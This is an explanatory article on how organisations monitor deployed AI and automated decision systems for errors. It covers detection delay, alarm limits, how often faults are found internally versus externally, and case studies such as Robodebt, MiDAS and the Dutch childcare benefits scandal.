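# Monitoring deployed AI decision systems: how errors are detected, who watches, and why complaints are not enough

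## How a small error rate becomes large harm

Banks, insurers, hospitals and government offices use AI decision systems to make, or largely determine, many decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, which insurance claims to pay, which scans a doctor should look at again, and what to tell a customer about a refund. An AI decision system is software that makes these decisions using a learned model (a mathematical function whose settings come from past data) or some other automated scoring. Such a system can be right 95 times in 100 and still do a great deal of damage. A clerk who misunderstands a rule mishandles only their own cases, but a fault in shared software repeats in every case that meets the same conditions until someone notices and fixes it.

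The model is often a small part of the system. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, also counts the data feeds, the servers, the application that uses the output and the people who run the system as parts of it, because much of the operational risk lies there. Even a good model will produce wrong decisions if it receives an income figure that was converted incorrectly.

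Two organisations often share responsibility for an AI system. Under the European Union's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, typically on its own customers, patients or citizens. An agency that builds and uses its own system is both. When the roles are separate, the provider usually knows what changed in an update, while the deployer holds the case files that would show the effects.

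### What monitoring covers

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops with about 200 outside experts on how organisations monitor AI systems in use, and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting publication, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), uses deliberately broad definitions. "Post-deployment" means the period after a system enters at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" means any type of measurement, potentially continuous. Repeated measurement is the useful kind for catching faults, because a single check cannot reveal a change.

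Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The right-hand column applies each one to an office that pays benefits.

| Category | What it asks | At a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Does it refuse the right claims? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across the infrastructure? | Does every claim get a decision on time? |
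| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and its output good? | Can a claimant understand the refusal letter? |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Can a fraudster fool it with forged payslips? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Does each refusal come with the notice the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do eligible families end up with the money? |

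Wrong decisions belong mainly to the functionality row, but the tools that software teams have used longest belong to the operational row, so errors can go unseen. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that serves large language models, separates loud failures, such as crashes and timeouts, from silent ones, in which the system returns a normal response and passes every health check but gets the task wrong. More generally, a silent failure is a fault that triggers no alarm and leaves every tracked measure looking normal. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies 53% of the publicly verifiable incidents it examined as silent. The true share may well be higher, because that count leaves out failures that nobody has discovered yet.

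*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that Wu built and runs. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, despite 4,286 automated software tests. In one, a logging bug saved an error page where the system expected news items. The language model downstream read the error text and wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face that had never happened, and the user received it as a routine digest. Wu selected only silent incidents from a single system, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how common such failures are elsewhere. They do show that a system can pass many tests while a failure goes undetected for two months.

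To catch a silent failure, an organisation has to compare decisions with something other than the system's own signals. The best comparison is ground truth, the correct answer for a case, established independently of the system. For a benefits claim, an experienced caseworker might decide the file afresh without seeing the software's answer. Ground truth is often scarce. A lender, for example, waits years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have. Rao and colleagues list missing ground truth and the difficulty of establishing baselines among the barriers to functionality monitoring. A baseline is the level and normal variation of a measure while the system works properly. Without one, nobody can tell whether a 23% refusal rate is high.

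Baselines also become outdated through drift, which is a change over time in the cases a system receives or in how those cases relate to the right answer. For example, a factory closure may send a benefits office thousands of claimants with unusual work histories, or a new law may change who is eligible. Either can raise the system's error rate even if no one changes the software.

There is little evidence from live use that the available tools solve these problems. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report only offline or controlled evaluations, and nine report tests in live production.

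### The arithmetic of delay

The number of additional people a fault harms follows from a short formula:

**extra wrong decisions = decisions per day × rise in error rate × (detection delay + repair delay)**

Detection delay is the time between the first wrong decision and the organisation recognising a fault. Repair delay is the time from that recognition until the wrong decisions stop.

Suppose a benefits agency decides 2,000 claims a day, seven days a week. It refuses 20% of them, or 400 a day, including 40 people it refuses wrongly (2% of all decisions). Then a software update raises wrongful refusals to 5% of decisions, or 100 people a day, and total refusals to 23%, or 460. Until the fault is fixed, the agency wrongly refuses 60 more people a day than before, which adds up to 420 in a week, 1,800 in thirty days and 21,900 in a year.

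The share of refused people who were refused by mistake has risen from one in ten to more than one in five. The change looks mild as an accuracy figure. If wrongful refusals were the only kind of error, accuracy would have fallen from 98% to 95%.

The formula comes from web service engineering. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) multiplies how often outages happen by the time it takes to detect and recover from them. For a Google-style service that must work 99.99% of the time, it gives 17 minutes per outage: two for monitoring to raise an alert, five for an engineer to start investigating and ten to fix the problem. Its three ways to reduce the damage, which are fewer outages, smaller outages and faster recovery, also apply to AI decision systems. If the benefits agency had first released its update to a tenth of claims, the fault would have wronged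 six extra people a day instead of 60. A two-minute alert is much harder to achieve for these systems, because a wrongful refusal looks exactly like a proper one, whereas an outage is obvious.

The formula assumes that the error rate jumps all at once. If drift raised the agency's rate evenly from 2% to 5% over 100 days, there would be about 3,000 extra wrongful refusals instead of 6,000, although a slow rise is also harder to spot. The formula also leaves out the 40 wrongful refusals a day that the agency was already making, about 14,600 a year. A system that was faulty from its first day has no period of normal operation to compare with, so the rise has to be measured against an outside benchmark, such as the error rate of the caseworkers it replaced.

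At the largest scale, even an improving system produces an enormous number of errors. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, reports that the AI startup Oumi tested the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results on 4,326 searches. The summaries were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so the remaining 9% amounted, by Oumi's analysis, to tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. (If every search produced a summary, the figure would be about 51 million.) Google objected that the test questions, which came from a benchmark built by OpenAI, contained mistakes and did not resemble what people search for. This objection matters for any estimate that multiplies an error rate by the number of cases, because the rate measured on test questions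 may be far from the rate on real cases, and multiplying by trillions magnifies the difference.

### How the harm compounds

Counting wrong decisions understates the harm of delay, because the people already wronged keep waiting while new ones join them. If everyone the agency wrongly refuses stays without money until the software is repaired, the total waiting time grows with the square of the delay. Thirty days of delay add up to roughly 27,000 claimant-days without benefit, and sixty days to four times as many, 108,000. These figures are optimistic because they assume the agency finds and pays everyone on the day of the repair.

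The sum demanded from one person can also grow. *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (Michigan Supreme Court, 2022) describes the cases of two men who sued over the state's automated fraud-detection system. In December 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he had misled it to get unemployment benefits he was not entitled to, and demanded $19,910, including penalties and interest. He protested in time, but the agency intercepted his tax refund in June 2015. It did not declare its notices void and accept that he had been eligible until the end of September, almost ten months after issuing them. Teddy Broe missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he had stopped using once his benefits ended. The agency demanded more than $8,000 from him and took nearly sixteen months to reverse its finding. Both men got back the money the agency had seized. Under Michigan's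 statute, interest on a fraud finding starts on the day the finding becomes final, so the longer a mistaken finding stands, the more the person owes.

Bauserman's tax refund also shows how an error can spread from one system to another. A wrong finding about unemployment benefits took effect in the tax system, which had no part in making it. In the example of the invented agency, a housing office might see "claim refused" in the shared database and deny a rent subsidy because of it. Repairing the claims software would not reverse that second refusal.

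Engineers periodically retrain models on recent cases, which can create a further feedback loop because the system's earlier decisions help determine which cases those are. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes this mechanism as a gate that admits a case and its outcome to the training data only when the decision was positive. A lender, for example, has repayment records only for the loans it granted, so if the model wrongly rejects a certain kind of borrower, the lender gets no records that would show the mistake. The benefits agency's problem could be worse if it treats past refusals as correct answers. Each day would then add 100 eligible people to the training data with the label "ineligible", and the next version of the model would learn to repeat the error. The loop does not form if cases enter the data regardless of the decision, for instance because caseworkers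 independently decide a random share of them.

People also respond to the system's decisions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a sampling loop, in which decisions shrink a group's share of the data with each round of training, in extreme cases until the group disappears. This could happen at the agency if people heard from neighbours that applying is pointless and didn't apply. If claims fell by a tenth, to 1,800 a day, wrongful refusals at the same 5% rate would drop from 100 to 90. The agency's figures would improve even though more eligible people went without help.

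### When a number is unusual enough to act on

The agency cannot count its wrongful refusals each day, because it does not know the correct decision for most claims. It can count total refusals, but these vary even when nothing is wrong, so somebody has to decide how far the refusal rate can move from 20% before it triggers an alert. The smaller the change that triggers an alert, the more false alarms the agency will get.

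The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely values spread around their mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For 2,000 independent claims a day, each with a 20% chance of refusal, random variation alone gives the daily refusal share a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. A small allowance for differences between days of the week brings this to about 1 point. When values follow a bell curve, about 95% fall within two standard deviations of the mean and 99.73% within three.

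Factories have long monitored production with control charts, which plot one measure over time, with a line at its average and a limit on either side. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* gives three standard deviations as the typical limit in the United States. At that setting, a process that is working normally has a 0.0027 chance of falling outside the limits at any one point, or about one false alarm in 370 points. The NIST page describes the underlying probability as "purely arbitrary" and dependent on how much risk managers will accept. According to *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to these charts, Walter Shewhart, who introduced them in 1924, chose three as a reasonable balance between searching for faults that do not exist and missing real ones.

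The table shows the trade-off using the agency's numbers. It is based on one measurement a day, measurements that follow a bell curve, and an update that raised refusals from 20% to 23%.

| Alarm limit | Refusal share that triggers it | False alarms, on average | Days to catch the fault, on average | Extra wrongful refusals by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | below 18% or above 22% | one every 22 days | 1.2 | about 70 |
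| 3 standard deviations | below 17% or above 23% | one every 370 days | 2 | 120 |
| 4 standard deviations | below 16% or above 24% | one every 43 years | 6.3 | about 380 |

These delays are short because the fault is large compared with the daily variation. If the update had raised refusals by only one percentage point, to 21%, the three-standard-deviation rule would have taken about 44 days on average to detect it. Checking the pattern of points, as well as whether any point crosses a limit, helps detect small, lasting shifts. In an example from NIST, the first 25 of 30 points on a chart lie above the average and the last five lie below it. The process has clearly changed, even though no point has crossed a limit.

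The agency's choice of limit should depend on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Moving from three standard deviations to two would mean about 16 more false alarms a year, and would spare roughly 50 people a wrongful refusal each time a fault of this size occurred. If an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in half a day, the extra alarms would take eight days' work a year, which seems worthwhile even if such a fault occurs only once a year. It would no longer be worthwhile if repeated false alarms led staff to stop checking new ones properly.

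## How often organisations find their own AI errors first

The benefits agency in the example can catch a jump in refusals within days only because somebody there measures the refusal rate. In many known AI failures, a customer, journalist, researcher, court or regulator noticed the fault before the organisation did, which is called external detection. The internal-detection share is the number of faults an organisation found first, divided by all the faults found. Figures from research on AI range from 5% to 62%, largely because the studies use different records and count different kinds of fault.

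### What the public record shows

The lowest figure, 5.0%, comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and near harm involving AI. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) narrowed its 1,365 records to 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the oversight of systems in use, excluding deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes. Organisations had detected 24 of the 480 through their own monitoring. The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings.

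Mumtaz and colleagues also scored each incident against the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, by automatically searching the reports for keywords. Under the AI Act, 87.5% of the internally detected incidents counted as fully or partly compliant, compared with 5.3% of the rest. They call this gap their most consequential finding, and suggest that an organisation that can make only one improvement should start with internal monitoring.

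The comparison is partly circular. Article 72 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. The researchers judged whether a provider had done so by how the incident came to light and by words about monitoring in the reports, so any incident found by internal monitoring already had some evidence of compliance. The study's significance test cannot fix this, because it only shows that detection and compliance are related, and the scoring method guarantees some relation.

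Under the NIST framework the gap is much smaller: 95.8% of internally detected incidents showed high or moderate alignment, against 58.1% of the others. This measure still partly overlaps with internal detection, because one of the NIST items also concerns monitoring. The result is weak evidence that organisations which find their own faults also handle them better. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that such organisations may simply be better run. The label "non-compliant" can also mislead, because the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and an organisation whose system failed in 2021 could not have broken it.

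The 5.0% figure does not depend on the compliance scores, but it relies on news stories, which may not mention that staff already knew about a fault. Faults that staff fix quietly may never make the news.

*Evaluation Blindness*, the source of the earlier figure that 53% of incidents were silent, looks at how people found failures. It covers 36 real incidents documented in places such as court records, regulatory filings and company reports. Somebody discovered the 19 silent ones through an audit, a manual review or a user complaint. An audit may well be the organisation's own, so the silent share is not the same as the share found by outsiders. *Evaluation Blindness* also gives a median detection time for each type of failure:

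| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Real incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Servers or supporting services fail | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Integration | The application passes the model bad inputs, such as outdated documents | 10 | 4 | 2 days |
| Safety and compliance | Output breaks a law or policy, for example by leaking personal data | 13 | 8 | 3 days |
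| Model drift | The model's output changes without the deployer updating it | 4 | 2 | 5 days |
| Evaluation | The tests that should reveal faults are themselves faulty | 5 | 5 | 30 days |

The order is plausible, but the data are limited. The classification treats every evaluation failure as silent by definition, and without those five incidents the silent share falls from 53% to 45% (14 of 31). The author labelled all the incidents alone. A second engineer checked the type of failure in 20 of them and agreed each time, but did not check whether the failures were silent.

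The detection times do not fit the labels well either. Under the classification, silent failures take weeks to months to discover. Eight of the 13 safety and compliance incidents were silent, so if all eight had taken that long, the median for the 13 would also be weeks. It is three days, so the times are best read as a rough ranking. At least one of the incidents is also a doubtful example of AI, since the British Post Office's Horizon system was conventional accounting software.

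### What one company's internal records show

Company records include faults that never reach the news. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's internal incident database to compare hundreds of thousands of incidents involving generative AI services, which produce text or other content on request, with an equal number from the company's other cloud services. The generative AI incidents date from June 2020 to February 2024.

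| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents reported by automated monitors | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to repair, in the study's own units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

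People reported AI incidents almost three times as often as incidents in other services, but "people" includes both Microsoft's engineers and its customers, and the study does not separate them. Microsoft could therefore have detected anywhere from 62% of the AI incidents itself, if customers made all of these reports, to 100%, if engineers did. If each group made half, the share would be about 81%. The 38.3% figure is the share that automated monitors missed, so it is only an upper limit on external detection.

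This is partly because the AI services were new, with 45.9% still in development or preview. Many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of cloud service. Their monitoring was also less varied. Each monitor accounted for about four reported incidents on average, compared with 1.3 in other services. This may mean that the monitors covered fewer kinds of fault, or that the same faults kept recurring.

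The false-alarm figures suggest that more sensitive alarms would not have been enough. Making an alarm more sensitive reduces missed faults but increases false alarms, and Microsoft's AI monitors already did worse on both. People had to find more of the incidents themselves, and more of the monitors' alerts were false. The teams probably needed better metrics rather than different alarm limits.

Repairs also seem to take longer when organisations rely on people to report incidents. When people reported AI incidents, engineers had to pass 14.3% of them to a different team, compared with about 9% when monitors reported them. An automated alert often includes the name of the failing service and a link to a troubleshooting guide. Chen and colleagues found that engineers resolved monitor-reported incidents faster, though this may be partly because monitors catch the simpler faults.

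The biggest limitation for AI decision systems is that most of these incidents were not wrong answers. Among the serious incidents that the researchers classified by hand, 49.8% were mainly slow or degraded service and 35.7% were failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or a broken content filter, and the researchers note that users often reported these. If the same mix held for all incidents and monitors caught 70% of the slowdowns and failed deployments, they would need to catch only about 13% of the invalid outputs to reach 61.7% overall. A benefits agency should therefore not assume from Microsoft's overall rate that its own alarms would catch 62% of wrongful refusals.

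The data are also nearly three years old and come from a single company, so they say little about how well today's monitors work.

### Why 5% and 62% can both be true

Microsoft's database records faults even if nobody outside the company hears of them, whereas public databases depend on publicity. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the OECD's AI incident monitor collects cases from reputable media, while the AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public. They found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk fields routinely collect them. A company that catches a fault before it does harm therefore has no standard place to report it.

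A service's operators and its users can record the same failure differently. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) compares what operators and users of the code-hosting service GitHub reported during an outage on July 13, 2020. The operators began investigating at 4:06 am UTC and had found the cause by 5:53. No user had reported a problem when the investigation began, because it was early morning in Europe and late evening in the United States. User reports came later, as people started work. If the operators had finished the repair before then, users might have reported nothing.

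An example with invented figures shows how large this effect can be. Suppose AI systems develop 1,000 faults, of which the organisations' own monitoring catches 600 and outsiders find the other 400. If 2% of the internally found faults and half of the externally found ones become public, the public record contains 212 faults, 12 of which the organisations found first. Anyone working from that record would estimate internal detection at about 6%, when the true figure is 60%.

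In general:

**public internal share = (s × a) ÷ (s × a + (1 − s) × b)**

Here *s* is the true internal-detection share, *a* is the chance that an internally found fault becomes public, and *b* is the same chance for an externally found fault. Only the ratio of *b* to *a* affects the answer. In the example, an externally found fault is 25 times as likely to become public. The formula also works backwards from the 5% in the AI Incident Database:

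| How many times likelier an externally found fault is to become public | True internal share that would appear as 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 (equally likely) | 5% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 25 | 57% |
| 50 | 72% |

None of the three studies measures how often organisations find their own AI errors first, so we cannot determine this from the public record. Outsiders found nearly all of the faults that became public.

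### Fraud and security breaches

Two other fields have been counting who detects problems for much longer. One is occupational fraud, in which people misuse their jobs to take money or other assets from their employer. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has surveyed its members about their cases since the 1990s. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

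Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. No other method, including automated monitoring of transactions, accounted for more than 5%. Employees gave 55% of the tips, which exposed about 24% of all the frauds, and outsiders, such as customers and suppliers, gave 34%, which exposed about 15%. Counting employees' tips, internal audits and management reviews, organisations detected at least about 52% of the frauds internally.

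People inside the organisation mattered far more than automated alarms. Tips have been the most common means of detection in every edition since 1996. Caseworkers at a benefits agency may provide similar tips when they see strange refusals in the files they handle, though a plausible but wrong decision is probably harder to spot than a colleague's unexplained spending.

Automated monitoring rarely exposed frauds, but those it did expose had typically not lasted as long. According to ACFE, the median fraud had run for seven months when automated monitoring exposed it, 12 when a tip did and 24 when the police told the organisation. Frauds that leave clear traces in transaction data may be easier to catch early by any method, so these figures do not prove that monitoring would have halved the duration of the others.

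Detection of computer break-ins has changed much more. The security company Mandiant, now part of Google, investigates attacks for its clients. Its *M-Trends* report on its 2011 cases found that only 6% of victims had discovered the breach themselves. The median attacker had been inside the network for 416 days before detection. In 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases. The attackers told them in 14%, and another outside party did in 34%. The median time to detection was 14 days.

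Better monitoring probably explains some of this improvement. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business, credits improved internal visibility for the latest rise, from 43% in 2024 to 52%. But the kinds of attack have also changed. The 2011 report dealt mainly with espionage and financial crime, where intruders try to stay hidden. Ransomware attackers have to reveal themselves to demand payment, and in 2025 they alerted the victim in 44% of ransomware cases. These alerts shorten the time to detection without any improvement in defence. The figures also cover only Mandiant's own investigations, and Mandiant sells security services.

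A higher internal share does not guarantee faster detection either. The internal share rose by nine percentage points between 2024 and 2025, but the median time to detection also rose, from 11 days to 14. Mandiant attributes the increase largely to long-running espionage and North Korean IT workers operating inside companies. Both kinds of case had a median of 122 days.

The 5% for AI is not comparable with Mandiant's 6% for security breaches in 2011, because Mandiant's figures come from confidential investigations, while the AI figure comes from incidents that became public. The two figures therefore don't show that AI monitoring is about 14 years behind security monitoring. For a fair comparison, AI organisations would need to count the faults in their own records.

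### How an organisation can calculate its own share

The calculation itself is simple:

**internal-detection share = faults the organisation recognised before any outside report ÷ all confirmed faults discovered in the same period**

Most of the work in measuring how often an organisation finds its own errors first is keeping an honest list of faults. For each fault, the organisation should record when the wrong decisions began, when the first outside report arrived, when staff recognised the fault, and what alerted them. It should distinguish between alarms, routine checks of decisions and observations by staff, or the list will be as ambiguous as Microsoft's "people". It should also record warnings from the provider separately, because they mean that the deployer's monitoring missed the fault. Outages should be on a different list from wrong decisions, or they will inflate the share of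 errors the organisation appears to find first.

A fault should be classed as internally or externally detected according to whether the first report of it came from inside or outside the organisation. If a claimant's complaint arrives on Monday and an alarm fires on Wednesday, the detection is external, even if nobody reads the complaint until Friday. Faults that staff fix before anyone complains count as internal, and false alarms are excluded.

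Suppose the benefits agency confirms 20 faults in a year. Alarms detected nine, routine checks three and caseworkers two, while people outside the agency reported the other six. The internal-detection share is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Because there are so few faults, chance can shift this share a great deal, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. A drop from 70% one year to 60% the next would be very weak evidence that the agency had become worse at finding its own faults.

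The agency should also weight the share by the number of people harmed. Suppose each fault caused 60 extra wrongful refusals a day, and the faults the agency found first lasted three days while the others lasted thirty. The 14 faults it found first would have harmed 2,520 people, and the other six would have harmed 10,800. The agency would have found 70% of the faults first, but those faults would account for only 19% of the people harmed. The weighted figure is also harder to inflate by logging many trivial faults.

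Both versions leave out faults nobody has found, and both look better than they should if wronged people rarely complain. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. The agency can treat its own detections and outside reports as the two catches. Suppose outsiders also reported four of the 14 faults the agency had already found, bringing their total to ten. If the two groups find faults independently, the estimated number of faults is 14 × 10 ÷ 4 = 35. Only 20 are on the list, so about 15 remain undiscovered.

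The independence assumption is doubtful. Some faults are obvious to everyone, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Quick repairs have the opposite effect, because they give outsiders less time to notice a fault. The estimate is therefore only a rough guide, and the agency can calculate it only if staff keep logging complaints about faults they have already found.

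## Systems traced from first error to correction

The benefits agency needs a dated record of each fault to calculate its internal-detection share. Organisations rarely publish such records, but inquiries, courts and journalists have reconstructed the dates for a few large failures. In four of the five cases below, people outside the organisation exposed the fault: Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and the algorithm that now sets home-care funding for older Australians. In the fifth, the city of Amsterdam found the faults in its own welfare model, Smart Check, and dropped it.

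Most of these five cases are well known because they went badly. A fault that a caseworker spots in its first week doesn't lead to a royal commission, so these cases can show how warnings get lost but not how often they do.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Centrelink, Australia's welfare payments agency, ran from 2015 to recover supposed overpayments. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but Centrelink used annual income figures from the tax office. It divided each figure evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had reported.

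Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. In such cases, Centrelink raised a debt unless the person could produce old payslips or bank statements to show otherwise.

The averaging was simple division, with no learned model. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in December 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal ministers approved in 2015 still said that no new legislation was necessary. The first wrong debts under the scheme date from July 2015. An automated online version followed in 2016,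 and the volume rose from about 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 letters a week.

By the end of 2016, complaints had reached the newspapers. Easton (2017), in *Centrelink's debt recovery system*, reported that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began looking into the scheme in mid-January 2017 and published a report in April. The Ombudsman criticised the system's usability and transparency, and the department's communication with customers and staff, but accepted that the debts were accurate given the information Centrelink held. The calculations were correct, but they relied on annual totals, which cannot show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. Ministers could then cite the report in the scheme's defence. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office during the investigation.

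Centrelink's department was receiving more direct warnings at the same time. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in other cases that year. The department neither appealed nor changed its method. The tribunal does not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of hearing about his rulings. Early in 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department about the wrong debts she was seeing. In 2018 an outside law firm advised the Department of Social Services that the averaging was unlawful, and officials left the advice in draft.

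The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the scheme again in April 2019. That report followed up on the 2017 recommendations, according to the Ombudsman's *Did They Do What They Said They Would?*, so it started from the same questions. The government did not stop raising debts from averaging alone until November 2019, days before it conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had pursued.

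When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had announced refunds in May 2020, but correcting the debts caused further problems. The Ombudsman's office investigated complaints about the programme, which had by then been renamed. These concerned missing records, slow reassessments, interest charges and bankruptcy, according to the office's account, reproduced on the law blog barnoldlaw (2021).

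The department had all the information it needed, but it treated each successful appeal as one person's case, to settle and close. The government had also already counted the expected savings in its budget, so stopping would have meant admitting that they did not exist.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made almost the same mistake two years earlier. In October 2013 it switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which looked for people who had claimed unemployment benefits while earning. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described how the software spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have been working while claiming.

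The system also followed fixed rules when the figures did not match. It sent a multiple-choice questionnaire and treated a failure to answer within ten days as an admission of fraud, which carried a penalty of up to four times the benefit. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that former claimants no longer opened, as happened to Teddy Broe, one of the two men in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman* decision.

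In a first review, the agency re-examined 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without any human involvement. It decided that 93% were wrong. By August 2017 it had gone through 62,784 findings made between October 2013 and August 2015, and reversed about 70% of them:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share reversed | Wrong findings, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
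| Software with some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

Fraud findings were wrong less often when staff were involved, but the agency did not assign cases at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Staff involvement was still a weak safeguard, because 44% of the findings made with it were wrong.

An error rate this high is easy to measure. An experienced caseworker could decide ten of the cases afresh in a few days, and if 93% of findings are wrong, there is a better than 99% chance that at least seven of the ten will turn out wrong.

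The agency did have other signals. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that its income from fraud penalties had grown from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. An increase that large should prompt someone to check whether fraud has risen or is being measured wrongly. But the state had bought the system to catch more fraud, so the increase could be mistaken for success. Claimants, including Grant Bauserman, were also protesting.

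In April 2015 claimants and a trade union sued in federal court, and local journalists took up the story that summer. The agency stopped issuing findings by software alone at about the end of August, within five months of the lawsuit and far faster than in Australia. Repair was slower. The review took another two years, and the class action that Bauserman started in September 2015 reached a $20 million settlement in 2022.

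### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

People in Michigan and Australia who reached a judge or tribunal often won, but Dutch parents who did so mostly lost. Parents in the Netherlands pay for childcare and claim part of the cost back from the tax authority. For years the authority read the law as all or nothing, so a family could lose the whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a few hundred euros of their own contribution left unpaid. Repayment demands ran to tens of thousands of euros.

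The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading until October 2019. An official who looked only at court results would therefore have concluded that the decisions were sound. Overturn rates (the share of appealed or reviewed decisions that are reversed) can reveal a wrong rule only if the people hearing the appeals do not apply the same rule.

The scandal is often listed as an AI failure, and a learned model did play a part. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated lacking Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that staff saw a high score without the reasons for it. The model influenced whom staff checked, but the all-or-nothing rule determined how much those people lost. Some of the best-known families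 lost their payments for a reason unrelated to the model. In 2014 officials stopped payments to about 300 families because they suspected the childminding agency in Eindhoven that all of them used.

Those families objected immediately. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 of the families, which reached a similar conclusion and also recommended compensation, but the authority still did not pay.

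The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws began uncovering the wider pattern in 2018, helped by two persistent members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and was still processing compensation claims in 2025. No one has published an error rate for the risk model, so nobody can say how many of these parents would have avoided harm if it had not been used.

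### Australia's aged-care tool

Australia is now running another disputed system, and the dispute is unresolved. Since November 1, 2025, an algorithm has set how much public money an older person gets for help at home under the Support at Home programme. An assessor visits or telephones the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which converts them into a funding level. A separate algorithm determines how urgent the case is.

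The Integrated Assessment Tool consists mostly of written rules, with a statistical part. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls it a rules-based algorithm. According to an internal email from October 2025, included in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), two of the algorithm's three layers are set out in legislation. The third adjusts for complicating factors using regression equations (formulas with weights estimated from past data), which do not appear in the legislation. The official who wrote the email thought outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model".

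**Advice before launch.** The department tested the tool's questions on 22,002 older people in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. Taylor Fry, a consultancy, then assessed whether the trial data were good enough to build a system that would work alongside human funding decisions. It said it would be prudent to run such a system for a while without any effect on funding. Its brief did not cover whether the software could replace the human decision. It also noted that assessors had hardly used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

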